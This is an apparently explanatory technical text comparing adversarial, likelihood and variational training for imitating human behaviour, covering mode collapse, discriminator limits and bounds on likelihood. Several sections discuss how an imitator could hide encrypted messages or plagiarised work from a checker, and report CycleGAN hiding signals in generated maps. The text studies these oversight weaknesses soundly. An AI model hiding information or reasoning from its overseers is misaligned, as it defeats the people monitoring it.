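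Imitators A and B from the earlier example both have a value of −1.351, but adversarial training affects them differently. Against B, the best discriminator gives 0.513 to everything in the person's repertoire and 0 to the alien act. B performs that act in 5% of its samples and gets the worst possible score each time, so training removes it. Against A, the best discriminator gives refusals a perfect score of 1, but A never refuses and so never receives that score. This is one reason adversarial imitators tend to lose behaviour.

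An untrained imitator's responses are so easy to reject that *D* might be only 0.001. At that level log(1 − *D*) is nearly flat: its slope with respect to the discriminator's raw score (the number before it is squeezed into the range from 0 to 1) has a magnitude of only 0.001. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained the imitator to raise log *D* instead, which has a slope of 0.999 at the same point and leads to the same equilibrium.

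"Generative Adversarial Nets" proves that the generator's distribution *q* converges to the data distribution *p* if both networks have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum in every round, and each update improves *q* directly. The paper acknowledges that this guarantee does not carry over to real training, which changes the generator's weights rather than *q* itself.

The formula also says what a real, imperfect discriminator can establish. Its value cannot exceed the best discriminator's, so

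$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\big(V(D,G)+\log 4\big)$$

If a discriminator scores above −1.386 on a large set of fresh responses, the imitator differs from the person by at least a known amount. Likelihood gives no such lower bound unless the person's entropy is known. If the score is −1.386 or below, the discriminator has detected no difference, but a better one still might.

### Scores as rewards

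The derivative that guides the imitator exists only if a response can change slightly, as the brightness of a pixel can. Words cannot. For text, the usual remedy is reinforcement learning: the imitator writes a whole response, the discriminator's score *r*(*y*) serves as a reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. It relies on the identity

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[r(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[r(y)\,\nabla\log q(y)\big]$$

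where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the imitator's weights and the discriminator stays fixed during the step. The right-hand side needs the score of each response but not the score's derivative.

*A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) discusses an early system of this kind, SeqGAN. SeqGAN was rewarded with the discriminator's estimate of the probability that its text was genuine, and it worked well only after a first stage of maximum-likelihood training. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes a later system, TextGAIL, which starts from a pretrained language model such as GPT-2, treats each token as an action, and uses a reinforcement-learning method called proximal policy optimization to steady the noisy updates.

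The discriminator has to keep changing along with the imitator. Suppose the imitator answers directly 80% of the time, asks a question 19% and refuses 1%, while the person's rates are 70%, 25% and 5%. The best discriminator scores these responses 0.47, 0.57 and 0.83, so the reward correctly favours more refusals. If the trainer froze the discriminator there, the imitator would do best by refusing every time. If the trainer keeps updating it, the score for refusals falls to 0.5 as their rate reaches 5%, and once all the rates match, all three responses earn the same reward.

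Two methods from 2026 do this with current language models. *GLARE* trains a model to continue records of meetings. Its discriminator learns to rank the real continuation above several that the model has just written, and its scores become the model's reward, so nobody has to label which continuations are better. *Right in the Right Way* combines a discriminator with a verifier, which checks whether an answer is correct. The discriminator's score counts only for answers that pass, and the discriminator trains only on those, so it learns how correct machine answers differ from human ones rather than just how to spot mistakes. The discriminator trains alone for 20 steps before the language model starts to change. It also trains on a stored buffer of recent answers, because discriminators tend to forget how to detect earlier errors, which imitators can then make again.

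### When the imitator's probabilities are known

The original imitator can produce a response but cannot report how probable that response was. A language model can do both. Finn and colleagues asked what happens if the discriminator receives that probability and has to learn only the other half of the formula:

$$D_\theta(y)=\frac{p_\theta(y)}{p_\theta(y)+q(y)},\qquad p_\theta(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,e^{-c_\theta(y)}$$

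Here *p*<sub>θ</sub> is an energy-based model. A network assigns each response an energy *c*<sub>θ</sub>, and responses with higher energy are less probable. Dividing by *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one, but *Z* is usually a sum of far too many terms to calculate.

They first showed that the value of *Z* that suits the discriminator best is a standard sampling estimate of that sum, a weighted average over a mixture of the person's responses and the imitator's. With that *Z*, the derivative of the discriminator's loss matches the derivative of the energy-based model's negative log-likelihood, which is

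$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[\partial_\theta c_\theta(y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[\partial_\theta c_\theta(y)\big]$$

with the same weighted samples standing in for the second average. Each step lowers the cost of what the person did and raises the cost of what the energy-based model currently considers likely. By learning to spot the imitator, the discriminator is fitting a probability model of the person by maximum likelihood.

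The imitator's side of the game is different. Finn and colleagues gave it a loss that adds together the two versions described above, log(1 − *D*) and −log *D*. With the new discriminator, the sum simplifies to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\log q(y)-\log p_\theta(y)\big]=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

So the energy-based model minimises a forward KL from the person, and the imitator minimises a reverse KL from the energy-based model. Finn and colleagues saw this as a reason to use adversarial training even where likelihood is available. Under adversarial training, an imitator too simple to match the person will concentrate on some of the things the person does instead of spreading out over things nobody does. The single-Gaussian driver who steered at the obstacle half the time would settle on passing it on one side. This is safer, but it is a less complete imitation of someone who uses both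 sides.

This discriminator also has a fixed target, because the best *p*<sub>θ</sub> is the human distribution whatever the imitator does. Finn and colleagues thought this might make training considerably more stable.

### What a checker can catch

*Safe training procedures for human-imitators* uses Sudoku to illustrate the strength of adversarial training. The person always solves the puzzle and the imitator cannot. The discriminator only has to check that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit once and that the printed clues are unchanged, which it can do without solving the puzzle. If the imitator gets 40% of its grids right, a discriminator that attributes every faulty grid to the machine and every correct one to the person will name the source correctly 80% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the best discriminator facing A or B.

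Likelihood could also reveal the same failure. A proper Sudoku has one solution, so the answers of a person who always finds it have zero entropy, and any loss on these questions is the imitator's error. But the trainer would have to score the Sudoku questions separately and know in advance that the person never fails, whereas a discriminator can learn this regularity from examples.

The discriminator is less good at teaching the imitator to solve the puzzle. If the imitator never produces a correct grid, a strict checker rejects every attempt equally, so the reward doesn't indicate which came closest.

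### Errors that are easier to make than to find

Sudoku suits the discriminator because checking an answer is much easier than producing one. For many errors the reverse is true.

Taylor and colleagues warned about a discriminator that can judge grammar but not content, which is a mild case. It can only compare how often the imitator and the person write grammatically. It does not penalize an imitator that writes "the clinic opens on Tuesday" where the person would have written "Thursday", or one that names days at random. A discriminator that understood the sentences and had the clinic's timetable would fix this.

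Plagiarism is harder to deal with. Taylor and colleagues consider a system that learns to write novels from a collection of human ones. It could reword a single existing novel. To detect this, a checker might have to compare the result with every book the system could have used. Rewording can defeat a text search, although a reader with both books would see the resemblance. Taylor and colleagues credit Christiano with the conclusion that a checker needs more than superior intelligence, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. The example is especially awkward for adversarial training because a reworded human novel has most of the features of human writing.

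As a remedy, Christiano suggested having the system submit a report with each piece of work, such as a list of the books it drew on. In an adversarial game this would backfire, because the person's original novels would come with a short list or none, and the imitator would look most human by not listing the book it copied.

Someone who only rates the system's work could inspect the network's activations and might find the copied novel there. A discriminator cannot be given activations, because it has to guess whether a response came from the person or the machine, and the person has none. If only the machine's responses came with activations, the discriminator could identify them all without reading them. Good and bad imitations would then all score zero, and the reward would no longer favour the good ones.

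No amount of comparison would reveal the messages hidden in the cat pictures. The finest details of an ordinary picture are random noise, and a properly encrypted message looks the same to anyone without the key. Taylor and colleagues point out that this holds even if the discriminator is more intelligent than the imitator. Training against the discriminator neither rewards such messages nor discourages them if something else makes them useful.

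### Random strings from a short seed

Pseudorandom generators make this limit precise. These programs stretch a short random string, the seed, into a much longer string that looks random.

Suppose the person's response is a record of 1,000 fair coin tosses, so all 2<sup>1000</sup> strings are equally likely. The imitator picks a random 128-bit seed and stretches it to 1,000 bits. It can produce at most 2<sup>128</sup> different strings, or about one in 3 × 10<sup>262</sup> of those the person might produce. The forward KL is infinite, the reverse KL is at least 872 log 2, or 604 nats, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is almost exactly log 2, its maximum.

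By all three measures this is a terrible imitation, and a perfect discriminator would almost never classify its output as the person's. But to do this, it has to determine whether any seed produces a given string, and trying every seed at a billion billion per second would take about ten trillion years. If the generator is cryptographically secure, no efficient test does noticeably better than guessing. A practical discriminator can then reach a value of only about −1.386, the value for a perfect imitation, although the true maximum is about 0.

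*Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into a theorem about neural networks. It makes a standard assumption in cryptography, that secure pseudorandom generators exist in which each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits. Under this assumption, for a wide range of target distributions, there is a simple imitator network of fixed depth whose outputs are far from the target, yet no discriminator network of feasible size can tell the two apart. The theorem covers discriminators much larger and deeper than the imitator, as long as their output does not change too sharply with their input. Collecting more examples would not help, because the theorem already assumes unlimited data.

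They also tried an actual generator, with a 50-bit seed and a 200-bit output in which each bit depended on five bits of the seed. They trained four discriminators, with one to four hidden layers, to distinguish its output from random bits, and none did better than guessing. This is weaker evidence than the theorem, because the failure of small networks is little evidence that the task is infeasible. A computer could do it by trying all 2<sup>50</sup> (about 10<sup>15</sup>) seeds.

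Chen, Li and colleagues think it quite unlikely that ordinary adversarial training would ever produce such a generator. They also suggest that it might not matter if it did, because output that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from the person's should serve any practical purpose equally well. This argument is convincing for the coin tosses, but it doesn't cover the encrypted messages, because anyone who holds the key can efficiently tell the pictures apart, even though the trainer can't.

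*Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* proposes rewarding the imitator for entropy, that is, for spreading probability widely, because it might otherwise settle on a bad subset of the acceptable-looking responses. A reply to the post objects that the trainer first has to measure the entropy. A second model trained to estimate how probable each response is would miss the same differences as the discriminator. In the coin-toss example, it would estimate 1,000 bits of entropy because the strings look random, when the true figure is at most 128. The reply adds that bad responses may outnumber good ones. A sound plan may leave few choices open, while a plan with one subtle flaw can vary freely everywhere else, and rewarding entropy would then favour the flawed plans.

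The post's author answered that the imitator could produce its response bit by bit, outputting a probability for each bit before sampling it, which would make its entropy easy to estimate. Language models already work this way, which is also why they can be trained by likelihood.

### Why likelihood does not have this blind spot

Under maximum likelihood, the person tosses the coins and the loss depends on the probability the imitator gave to that exact string, so nobody has to recognise anything in the imitator's output. An imitator that can produce only 2<sup>128</sup> strings will almost certainly have given that string zero probability, which makes its loss infinite from the first example.

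Scoring by log-probability also penalizes hiding messages (steganography). If the person's bits are random, the best possible prediction gives each a probability of ½, for a loss of 0.693 nats per bit. A model that tried to encode a message by giving 90% probability to bits of its own choosing would average 1.204 nats per bit on the person's bits, a difference of 511 nats over 1,000 bits. *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* accordingly lists the absence of a "steganography problem" as the advantage of this scoring method.

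This is true of an imitator with the best possible score, but one with a good score could still be sending messages. By the same calculation as for the noise mixture, an imitator that behaved honestly in 1% of its responses and hid a message in the other 99% would lose at most 4.61 nats per response. The same limit applies to a novelist that plagiarised 99% of the time, as it did to the mixture that replayed stored training images.

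The discriminator that Finn and colleagues designed would also detect the stretched seed, because it receives *q*(*y*), the probability that the imitator produces the string *y*. The imitator produces each of its strings with a probability of about 2<sup>−128</sup>, while the person produces the same string with a probability of 2<sup>−1000</sup>, so *D* would be practically zero for those strings. But the imitator would have to compute *q*(*y*), and it can't do that for an arbitrary 1,000-bit string without searching for the seed.

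### A hidden signal in generated maps

*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) reports that a network hid information in its output during an ordinary experiment. CycleGAN, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2017, learns to translate between two kinds of picture without matched examples. In this case, one network turned aerial photographs into maps, and a second turned maps back into photographs. Two discriminators checked that the maps and photographs looked real. A further loss penalized differences between each original photograph and the one reconstructed from its map.

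After training on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps, the model reconstructed photographs from its generated maps suspiciously well. In one example, black dots on a white roof reappeared in the reconstruction even though the generated map showed the roof as plain grey. When Chu and colleagues amplified the map's contrast, they found a faint, fine-grained signal in areas that had looked empty. Adding noise of about 1% of the brightness range to the map, or saving it as a compressed JPEG, disrupted the reconstruction almost completely.

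Many different photographs correspond to the same map, since a map doesn't record details such as the colour of a roof. An ordinary map therefore cannot contain enough information to restore the original photograph. The networks could lower the round-trip loss only by hiding the missing details in the map, and the discriminators did not prevent this. As training went on, the second network became more sensitive to faint signals, which made the details easier to hide.

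A standard image-processing tool exposed the signal, so it was not cryptographically hidden, and a better discriminator could presumably have learned to detect it. Still, an adversarial objective can miss a difference that another part of the training rewards, as it did here. The same could happen to an imitator of people whose reward combines a discriminator's score with a measure of task success. Chu and colleagues planned to try removing the incentive to hide information by adding a spare channel to the map, where the networks could store it openly.

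## Mode collapse: the behaviour adversarial imitators leave out

A discriminator can correct only the responses an imitator produces, so a kind of behaviour that disappears during adversarial training may never come back. Researchers call this disappearance mode collapse, after the modes, or peaks, of a distribution. They have studied it mostly in image generation, where the imitator is called the generator and the whole system is called a generative adversarial network (GAN). Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) reports that total collapse onto one output is rare but partial collapse is common. For example, a generator may make many pictures of the same dog from different angles.

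### Chasing the discriminator around a ring

Against any fixed discriminator, the generator does best by always producing the single response with the highest score. Optimal play is guaranteed to produce a perfect imitation only if the discriminator is fully optimised against each version of the generator. If the generator is instead fully optimised against each version of the discriminator, the solution is a generator that produces only one response. Alternating updates favour neither order, but Goodfellow observes that they often behave as if the generator were fully optimised at each step.

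The generator also learns about the data only through the discriminator, which trains on small batches. A response that a person gives once in 1,000 occasions is missing from 94% of batches of 64. Maximum likelihood uses small batches too, but when the rare response turns up, the update directly raises its probability. In adversarial training, the update raises the discriminator's score for that response. This helps only if the generator already produces something close enough for the gradient of the score to move its output towards that response.

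Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, demonstrated the problem with points on a plane. The data form eight small round clusters, equally spaced on a circle of radius 2. Each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.02, so neighbouring clusters are about 77 standard deviations apart. The formula for the best discriminator, *p*/(*p* + *q*), shows how training goes wrong:

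1. The generator moves its points towards the highest score and ends up on one cluster.
2. It now puts all its probability on a cluster that holds an eighth of the data. The best discriminator scores that cluster at 1/9 and the other seven at 1.
3. The generator moves its points to another cluster, where the score is higher.
4. The discriminator lowers the score there to 1/9. The first cluster no longer contains any generated points, so its score returns to 1.

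In the experiment, the generator rotated through the clusters without settling and never put significant probability on more than one at a time.

Metz and colleagues' remedy, called unrolling, is to compute the discriminator's next few updates in advance and adjust the generator against the discriminator that would result. Moving all its samples to one cluster then no longer lowers the generator's loss. With ten unrolled steps, the generator quickly spread its samples over all eight clusters and kept covering them. The computation needed for each training step rises in proportion to the number of unrolled steps.

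They also made a dataset with 1,000 kinds of image by placing a random handwritten digit in each of the red, green and blue channels. With a discriminator a quarter the size of the generator, the generator produced an average of 31 kinds after ordinary training and 327 with ten steps of unrolling. With a discriminator half the generator's size, the averages were 628 and 817. Larger models produced all 1,000 kinds without unrolling.

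### What a limited discriminator allows

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved that a small discriminator can leave collapse undetected even if training goes perfectly. Draw *m* responses at random from the person, and build an imitator that only ever repeats those. Let the discriminator have *k* adjustable parameters. With very high probability, no discriminator of that design can separate the imitator from the person by more than a small margin ε, provided that

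$$m\;\ge\;\frac{C\,k\,\log(k/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^{2}}$$

where *C* depends on the range of the training loss and on how sharply the loss and the discriminator can change.

The proof relies on random sampling, as an opinion poll does. For a single discriminator with scores between 0 and 1, the average score over *m* random responses is within ε of the true average, except with a probability of at most 2*e*<sup>−2*m*ε²</sup>. The number of meaningfully different discriminators grows exponentially with *k*, so a sample whose size is roughly proportional to *k* is accurate for all of them at once. Doubling the size of the discriminator therefore only about doubles the number of distinct outputs needed to pass it. More training data doesn't raise that number, because the limit comes from *k*.

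This result applies to any human distribution and doesn't rely on cryptography, unlike the limit set by pseudorandom generators. A likelihood test would again expose the imitator immediately if the person has many possible responses.

An unlimited discriminator would have a different problem, because it could memorise the record and reject even a perfect imitator. This is possible because, as Arora and colleagues show, in high dimensions even a large sample from a Gaussian is at the maximum Jensen–Shannon divergence, log 2, from the Gaussian itself. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) describes the resulting compromise, in which the set of possible discriminators must be rich enough to tell distributions apart but small enough for the results to hold beyond the training data.

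### Counting outputs with the birthday paradox

The theorem shows that a collapsed generator could satisfy a discriminator, but not that training produces one. To find out, Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, estimated how many different images real generators could make. If a generator has *N* equally likely outputs, a sample of *s* contains a repeat with probability

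$$1-e^{-s^2/2N}$$

The chance of a repeat reaches 50% when the sample size *s* is about 1.18 times the square root of *N*, the number of equally likely outputs, so 23 people have an even chance of a shared birthday. Arora and Zhang used the simpler rule that if repeats are likely in a sample of *s*, there are about *s*² outputs. Generated images are rarely identical in every pixel, so they used a program to pick out the 20 most similar pairs in each sample, then judged by eye whether any were duplicates.

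The first generators tested were trained on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. At least half of a standard GAN's samples of about 400 faces contained duplicates, which suggests it could produce fewer than 160,000 distinct faces. The exact formula gives about 115,000. At 640 faces the chance of a duplicate was 90%, which implies about 89,000, so the two estimates are fairly consistent. A GAN with an added encoder, which maps images back to the generator's random input, needed samples of 1,000 to produce duplicates at least half the time, suggesting about a million distinct faces.

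CIFAR-10 contains 6,000 small colour photographs in each of ten classes. For a leading GAN trained on it, samples of 50 were enough to find duplicate cars or frogs, but finding duplicate aeroplanes, birds, deer or ships took samples of 500. By the squaring rule, the generator could produce about 2,500 different cars, fewer than the 6,000 in the data set. The duplicates did not closely resemble any training image, so the generator was not just copying its training data.

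The test can give a low count for a generator that produces many different images but with very uneven probabilities. An image with a probability of 10% would appear at least twice in 61% of samples of 20, however varied the other images were. Arora and Zhang point out that such unevenness would also be a failure of training.

They also varied the size of the discriminator and found that the number of faces grew almost in proportion to it before levelling off. This matches the theorem's prediction, though they call the experiment crude. But the theorem does not explain why the collapse was so severe. Leaving out the constant and the logarithm, a discriminator with a million parameters and a margin of 0.1 gives 100 million outputs, far more than the generators had.

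Adversarial training did not prevent added behaviour either. Of 900 bedroom images generated by another GAN, 43 (about 5%) contained the same pattern of noise. Imitator B does something the person never does in about the same share of its outputs.

### The same network trained in different ways

Counting duplicates did not work for variational autoencoders because the faces they generated were too blurry to compare. Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, instead estimated likelihoods for handwritten digits. They trained the same generator architecture both variationally and adversarially. A GAN's generator gives no probability for an image, so they added Gaussian noise to its output and estimated the probability of each test image, averaged over all possible random inputs.

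The variational model reached a log-likelihood of 991 nats per image and the GAN 627. (Log-likelihoods can be positive because probability densities can exceed one.) The GAN scored nearly the same on training and test images, so it had not memorised its training images. The digits it produced were badly skewed, with 37 ones and a single two among 100 samples. But producing a digit ten times too rarely lowers the log-likelihood of each image of that digit by only log 10, or 2.3 nats, so the skew explains very little of the 364-nat gap.

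Wu and colleagues then looked for random inputs that would make each generator reproduce a given image. The variational model matched almost every image, while the GAN failed on some, including images it had trained on. The GAN was missing particular ways of writing a digit, which counting how often it produced each digit would not reveal.

Grover, Dhar and Ermon (2017), in *Flow-GAN*, avoided estimation by using a reversible generator. Running it backwards gives the exact random input for any image, and from that its exact likelihood. The same network can then train by likelihood, adversarially, or on a mixture of the two:

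$$\min_G\max_D\;V(D,G)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[\log q(y)]$$

The sample scores in the table below come from a separate classifier. They are higher when each image clearly belongs to a class and the images vary across classes. Higher sample scores and lower losses are better.

| Training | Digits: test loss (nats) | Digits: sample score | CIFAR-10: test loss (bits per colour value) | CIFAR-10: sample score |
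|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | −3,335 | 7.42 | 3.54 | 2.92 |
| Adversarial | −1,604 | 9.24 | 8.53 | 5.76 |
| Both | −3,343 | 9.37 | 4.21 | 3.90 |

The mixture had the best likelihood and sample score for digits but was a compromise for CIFAR-10. Under purely adversarial training, likelihood got steadily worse as the samples improved. The sample scores are weak evidence of variety, since a generator with one perfect picture per class would score as well as one with thousands. Grover and colleagues showed that simply adding a little noise to stored training images could produce a model that beat the adversarial generator on both likelihood and sample score.

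The adversarial loss of 8.53 bits is worse than the 8 bits from guessing uniformly among 256 brightness levels. This should not all be attributed to missing kinds of picture. Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs*, found a similarly poor likelihood in generated faces and traced it to pixels that were too strongly correlated. The generator had concentrated its probability in a region of almost no volume, and nearly all real images fall outside it. Even one such error can make the forward KL large. If a generator gets everything right except one Gaussian measurement, whose standard deviation is a tenth of what it should be, the forward KL is 47 nats.

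Wu and colleagues added noise, which largely hides this problem, and they checked that the shape of the noise could not explain their gap. Their smaller gap is therefore better evidence of missing behaviour than Grover and colleagues' larger one.

### How much the divergence explains

A common explanation for mode collapse, given for example in the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks in Computer Vision* (2019), is that adversarial training in effect minimises the reverse KL, which hardly penalises omissions. There is some truth in this. Poole, Alemi and colleagues (2016), in *Improved generator objectives for GANs*, worked out what the usual practice of training the generator to raise log *D* means against the best discriminator. The generator's loss becomes

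$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\log\left(1+\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\right)\right]$$

A perfect imitator has a loss of log 2. Imitator A, which never refuses, is only 0.026 nats worse, while imitator B's loss is infinite. When Poole and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to two clusters, this loss favoured one cluster even more strongly than the reverse KL did. With the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the Gaussian spread over both clusters, unlike in Huszár's experiments, so the behaviour of that divergence seems to depend on the data.

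The divergence is also a matter of choice. Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, extended the adversarial game to a whole family of divergences, each defined by a convex function *f* with *f*(1) = 0:

$$D_f(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y q(y)\,f\!\left(\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right)$$

Setting *f*(*u*) = *u* log *u* gives the forward KL, and *f*(*u*) = −log *u* gives the reverse. The discriminator's task changes with *f*, but the generator still minimizes the same quantity that the discriminator maximizes. When Nowozin and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to a mixture, the best fit had a standard deviation of 1.83 under forward KL, 1.75 under Jensen–Shannon and 1.63 under reverse KL. Three different divergences produced equally realistic images of classrooms.

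Goodfellow makes two arguments against blaming mode collapse on the choice of divergence. First, GANs that target the forward KL still produce few modes. Second, minimising the reverse KL should lead a generator to cover as many modes as it can, but GANs often cover fewer. The ring supports the second argument, because a generator that perfectly reproduces one of the eight clusters has a reverse KL of log 8, or 2.08 nats, and adding a second cluster would lower it to 1.39.

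*Learning Implicit Generative Models by Teaching Explicit Ones* (2018) explains why targeting the forward KL may not help. An adversarial trainer has to estimate it from the generator's own samples, by averaging (*p*/*q*) log(*p*/*q*). For every response that imitator A gives, *p*/*q* is 0.95, so the estimate is −0.049 nats. The true forward KL is infinite, but the missing refusals never enter the average, so A appears slightly better than a perfect imitator.

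Other experiments do show an effect of the divergence. Poole and colleagues kept the network and the discriminator's objective fixed and changed only the generator's divergence. They judged the pictures by eye and found that, on CIFAR-10, the divergences that penalise omissions more gave more varied pictures with no obvious loss of quality. *Bidirectional Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Gradient Estimation* (2020) found that forward KL captured far more modes than reverse KL on a simple mixture. But f-GAN with forward KL captured an average of only 466 of the 1,000 kinds of stacked digits, and sometimes collapsed.

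No experiment measures how much each possible cause contributes to a given loss of coverage. In Metz and colleagues' stacked-digit experiments, though, a larger discriminator raised coverage twentyfold and unrolling raised it tenfold, while the divergence stayed the same. This suggests that severe collapse comes mostly from optimisation and weak discriminators. The divergence matters more when the generator is too simple to cover everything.

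### Repairs, and image GANs in 2026

The Wasserstein GAN, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the Jensen–Shannon divergence with a distance that depends on how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. This distance still indicates a direction for improvement when generated and real images don't overlap. The discriminator becomes a critic, which scores real images higher than generated ones, with a limit on how steeply its score can change. Danihelka and colleagues found that this method worked better than two older losses. But in practice the critic is also a network of limited size, so the theorem of Arora and colleagues still applies. The adversarial results in the Flow-GAN comparison also came from this method.

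Another repair, minibatch features, lets the discriminator compare each image with others in its batch and reject images that are too alike. Goodfellow reports that this reduced collapse enough for other faults, such as animals with the wrong number of legs, to become more obvious. The method works best on severe collapse, because milder collapse rarely produces repeats within a batch. For example, a generator limited to 115,000 equally likely faces would repeat one in fewer than 2% of batches of 64.

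Metz and colleagues tried to stop the generator from cycling between clusters by training it against several past discriminators at once. On the ring, this brought no visible improvement, and using older discriminators made training less stable. The generator exploited regions that the old discriminators had never learned to score properly. Another option is to replay old samples to the current discriminator, but if those samples covered a full circuit of the ring, they would look like the real data even though the current generator was producing only one cluster.

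Adding a likelihood term, as Grover and colleagues did, penalises omissions directly, but it works only for a generator that can report its probabilities.

None of these repairs has fully solved mode collapse. *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026) still describes it as the central concern with adversarial training, after a decade of stabilisers, data augmentation and hybrids with diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. GANs still have the advantage of producing an image in a single pass. *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) points out that a generator may cover every mode but produce too little variety within each, and that this problem responds to different remedies from those that work for missing modes.

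In a recent example, *Cluster Aggregated GAN (CAG)* (2025) sorted a coffee maker's power readings into six patterns, each with between 6% and 33% of the real data. All seven existing generators in the comparison put at least 91% of their output into one pattern, and five put all of it there. The proposed method first separates the readings into operating states, then trains on each. It produced all six patterns but put 59% of its output into one of them, so the frequencies were still wrong. It also requires sorting behaviour into kinds before training, which is much easier for a coffee maker's power readings than for a person's letters.

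## Training with hidden variables and a lower bound on likelihood

In Wu and colleagues' comparison, the variationally trained generator could reproduce almost every handwritten digit, including some that the adversarially trained one could not. Variational training keeps this advantage of likelihood training for imitators that make hidden choices before they respond, whose likelihood would take far too long to calculate directly.

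Taylor, the first author of the 2016 agenda, proposed training with hidden variables for imitating people because predicting a person's text bit by bit may be harder than writing something similar. The imitator first generates auxiliary data *a*, such as the parse tree of a sentence, and converts it into the response, *y* = *f*(*a*). During training, the system also sees the sentence the person actually wrote and samples parse trees that could have produced it. The trainer uses these samples to estimate how likely the imitator was to write that sentence. *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* calls this approach retrodiction, because the system only has to show in hindsight that the person's answer was likely. Christiano pointed out that the approach closely resembles a variational autoencoder.

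### The bound and its gap

Call the auxiliary data a plan. The imitator chooses plan *a* with probability *q*(*a*) and then gives response *y* with probability *q*(*y*|*a*). A second network, the encoder, looks at the person's response and guesses the plan, giving each one a probability *r*(*a*|*y*). The true posterior, *q*(*a*|*y*), is the probability that the imitator was following plan *a*, given that it responded with *y*. For any plan, the definition of conditional probability gives

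$$q(y)=\frac{q(a,y)}{q(a\mid y)}=\frac{q(a,y)}{r(a\mid y)}\cdot\frac{r(a\mid y)}{q(a\mid y)}$$

Taking logarithms and averaging over plans drawn from the encoder leaves the left-hand side unchanged, since it does not depend on *a*:

$$\log q(y)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{a\sim r}\left[\log\frac{q(a,y)}{r(a\mid y)}\right]}_{\text{evidence lower bound}}+\;\mathrm{KL}\big(r(a\mid y)\,\|\,q(a\mid y)\big)$$

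The trainer can estimate the first term because it depends only on the encoder's guess and the probabilities of the imitator's own two steps. The second term measures the error in that guess as the divergence between the guessed posterior and the true one. This divergence is never negative, so the first term never exceeds the log-likelihood, and the gap between them equals the divergence.

For example, suppose an imitator responds to requests for favours. It plans to accept 60% of the time and to decline 40% of the time. It replies "let me check my diary" in 10% of the cases where it plans to accept and 35% of those where it plans to decline. The probability of the diary reply is 0.06 + 0.14 = 0.20, and its logarithm is −1.609. Given that reply, the true posterior is 30% accept and 70% decline. An encoder that guesses 50% for each gives a bound of

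$$0.5\log\frac{0.06}{0.5}+0.5\log\frac{0.14}{0.5}=-1.697$$

The gap is 0.087 nats, which is also the KL divergence between the guess and the true posterior.

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) showed how to train both networks at once with ordinary gradient methods. If the plan is a list of numbers, the encoder can output a mean and a spread, and the plan is the mean plus random noise scaled by the spread. A small change in the encoder then makes a small change in the plan, so the gradient can pass through the plan to the encoder. Written plans change only in discrete steps, so they need the reinforcement-learning methods that adversarial training uses for text.

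Averaged over everything the person might do, the shortfall from a perfect score has two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(r(a\mid y)\,\|\,q(a\mid y)\big)\Big]$$

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) calls these the modelling error and the inference error. The inference error makes it harder to compare two imitators. The person's unknown entropy cancels when a trainer compares their likelihoods on the same responses, but the inference errors do not cancel when the trainer compares their bounds. The imitator with the worse bound may therefore be more faithful but have a worse encoder.

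### Averaging several guesses

Taylor's scheme averages the ratio *w* = *q*(*a*, *y*)/*r*(*a*|*y*) itself, whereas the lower bound averages its logarithm. The ratio's average is exactly *q*(*y*), as long as the encoder gives some probability to every plan that could have produced the response, but an estimate from a single guess is usually far too low. If the encoder gives a probability of 90% to the plan to accept, the ratio for the diary reply is 0.067 nine times out of ten and 1.4 the rest of the time, which averages 0.20.

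Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, train on the logarithm of an average over *k* guesses:

$$\mathcal{L}_k=\mathbb{E}_{a_1,\dots,a_k\sim r}\left[\log\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{q(a_i,y)}{r(a_i\mid y)}\right]$$

With *k* = 1 this is the ordinary bound. They prove that extra guesses never loosen it, and that it approaches the log-likelihood as *k* grows, provided the ratio cannot become arbitrarily large. For the diary reply, whose log-likelihood is −1.609, the bounds are:

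| Encoder's probability for "accept" | 1 guess | 2 guesses | 10 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (correct) | −1.609 | −1.609 | −1.609 |
| 50% | −1.697 | −1.653 | −1.618 |
| 90% | −2.404 | −2.246 | −1.831 |
| 100% | −2.813 | −2.813 | −2.813 |

More guesses do not help the encoder in the last row, because it never proposes the plan behind most diary replies.

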